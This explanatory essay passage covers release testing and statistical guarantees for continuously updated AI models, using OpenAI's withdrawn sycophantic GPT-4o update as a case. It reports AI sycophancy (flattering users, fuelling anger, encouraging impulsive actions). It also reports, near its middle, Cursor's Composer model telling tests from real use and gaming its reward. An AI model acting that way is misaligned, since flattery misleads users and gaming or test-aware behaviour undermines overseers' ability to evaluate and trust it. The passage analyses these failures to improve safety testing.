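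OpenAI used several kinds of test and still released a model that it had to withdraw. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

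The model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it chose to trust the positive results over the testers. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and the company changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

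OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged flattery, but the company had no test to enforce them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals were so clearly different from the ones it wanted. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when user trials look good.

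OpenAI's update was occasional and not part of continuous learning, so the comparison with Cursor is only partial. But user reactions also improved in OpenAI's trial, which shows why such improvements are weak evidence of safety. A formal guarantee might not have helped either, because if the minimum had applied to users' approval, high-confidence policy improvement could have correctly certified that the flattering model met it.

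Rolling back to an earlier version of a model makes that version a fallback policy, but only after something has gone wrong. SOOPER instead switches to its fallback policy when it predicts that the next action could break the limit. A rollback shortens the period of bad performance but doesn't limit how bad it gets, and it can't undo what people did on the model's advice.

### Release tests and statistical guarantees

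When the data are unclear, a new version passes a release test like Cursor's, which checks for evidence that the version is worse. The same version would not meet a statistical guarantee, which requires evidence that it is good enough.

Suppose a company tests the old and new versions on 500 fresh tasks each, and the old one solves about 60%. Chance alone gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of

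$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 0.031,$$

or 3.1 percentage points. At the usual 5% level, only a measured drop of more than 5.1 points counts as significant, so a version that is really 1 point worse passes 91% of the time. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the new version is at most 2 points worse, the company would have to see it score at least 3.1 points *better*.

Small losses can also add up. If the company compares each version only with the one before, ten versions in a row that are each 1 point worse have about a 38% chance of all passing. With a release every five hours, the assistant could lose 10 points in about two days. Comparing every version with a fixed reference would make this much less likely.

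A company whose new version fails can adjust it and test again. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 bad versions passes is 64%. Statistical guarantees also weaken with repetition. By Thomas's corrected bound, setting $\delta = 0.05$ per release would guarantee nothing after about four days at Cursor's fastest release pace.

More tasks would narrow the margin of error, but they also have to measure the right things. Cursor said in May 2026 that existing benchmarks don't capture communication style or how much effort a model puts into a task very well, though both matter to users. Cursor's model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Cursor's Federico Cassano said in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and then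 tries tricks to earn more reward.

A release test can still stop a version that is much worse on the chosen tasks, and it needs no model of the users. But it can't replace a limit on the probability of failure.

### What companies choose to publish

Cursor's articles promote its own products, and Luo and colleagues worked for the companies whose system they tested. Their figures may still be right, but a company has less reason to write about a learner that broke its limits than about one that stayed within them. The published cases can therefore show that online learning is possible under certain limits, but not how often it fails.

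Admissions of failure are more convincing because they go against the company's interest. Cursor, for example, gains little by describing how Composer cheated. But companies also choose how much to admit. The software developer Simon Willison criticised OpenAI's first account of the flattering update as "relatively thin", then welcomed the fuller one that followed (Willison, 2025). The public had already seen that fault, but a version that fails an internal test may leave no public record.

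The health trials offer a better model of disclosure. US rules required the Oralytics team to register the trial's design in advance, and the team published its failures, with the date of each and the number of people affected. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) deliberately draws on both the failures and the successes of such trials. To estimate how often Composer falls below its floor, an outsider would need a similar record for every version, including those that Cursor tested but never released.
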